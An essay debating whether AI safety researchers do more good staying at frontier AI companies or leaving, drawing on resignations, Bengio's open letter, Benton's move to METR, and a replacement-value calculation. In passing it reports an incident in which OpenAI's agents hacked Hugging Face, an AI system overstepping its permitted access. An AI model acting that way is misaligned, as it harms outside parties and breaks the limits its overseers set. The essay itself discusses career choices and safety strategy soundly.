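Many technical safety jobs are at the companies that build the most powerful AI. An earlier essay, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising such jobs. It argued that OpenAI's push for larger models had led Google and others to compete, that Anthropic seemed to be doing the same, and that the job board didn't warn applicants about the companies' past behaviour.

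The dispute became much more prominent in autumn 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Others had left with similar warnings, but this time key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

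On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that for a long time he had played down his colleagues' warnings and told himself that others would find solutions in time, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He called this motivated reasoning. It is a fair warning to anyone whose salary and friendships depend on a company, though it doesn't show that a particular person's reasons for staying are wrong.

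Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explained that he was moving because competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to spend too little on safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving also thinks that many employees of these companies could do more good by starting their own projects, though it has an interest in persuading them because it is looking for founders to fund.

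People who stay at an AI company can do work that outsiders cannot. MATS notes that outsiders cannot study how to add a safety measure to a company's products without making the model worse at something else. *Techies Wanted* adds that a company's internal policies can affect the most advanced systems immediately, whereas a law may take years. Shlegeris's plan for reducing risk through a few worried employees also requires such people to stay, because if they left, probably no one inside would use the methods that outside researchers develop for them.

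The staff who endorsed Coxon's warning show that a person can accept Bengio's view of the danger without acting on his advice. But a good safety team can make a company look more responsible than it is. *Techies Wanted* itself warns that work on a company's tests or policies could do more harm than good if it disguises dangerous behaviour.

Whether a researcher should stay at a company depends partly on who would take the job instead. Suppose the researcher would do 3 units of good inside the company or 2 outside it, and a replacement would do 2 inside. Staying adds only 1 unit, since the replacement would have done the other 2, so leaving does more good. If the best available replacement would do only half a unit, staying adds 2.5 units and does more good than leaving. Employers complain of a shortage of senior researchers, which suggests that these researchers are hard to replace, but the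 shortage also makes them valuable to outside groups.

The calculation also has to include the harm a researcher's work might do. A researcher who makes models more reliable may help the company sell them and speed up the race, while one who looks for dangerous behaviour before release may slow the race down. Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for people whose "safety" work mostly improves the product, or whose warnings managers can ignore, and least convincing for people who can delay a release or who see evidence that outsiders cannot. Some outsiders do see such evidence. Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate the Hugging Face incident independently. The more often companies allow this, the less a researcher gives up by leaving.
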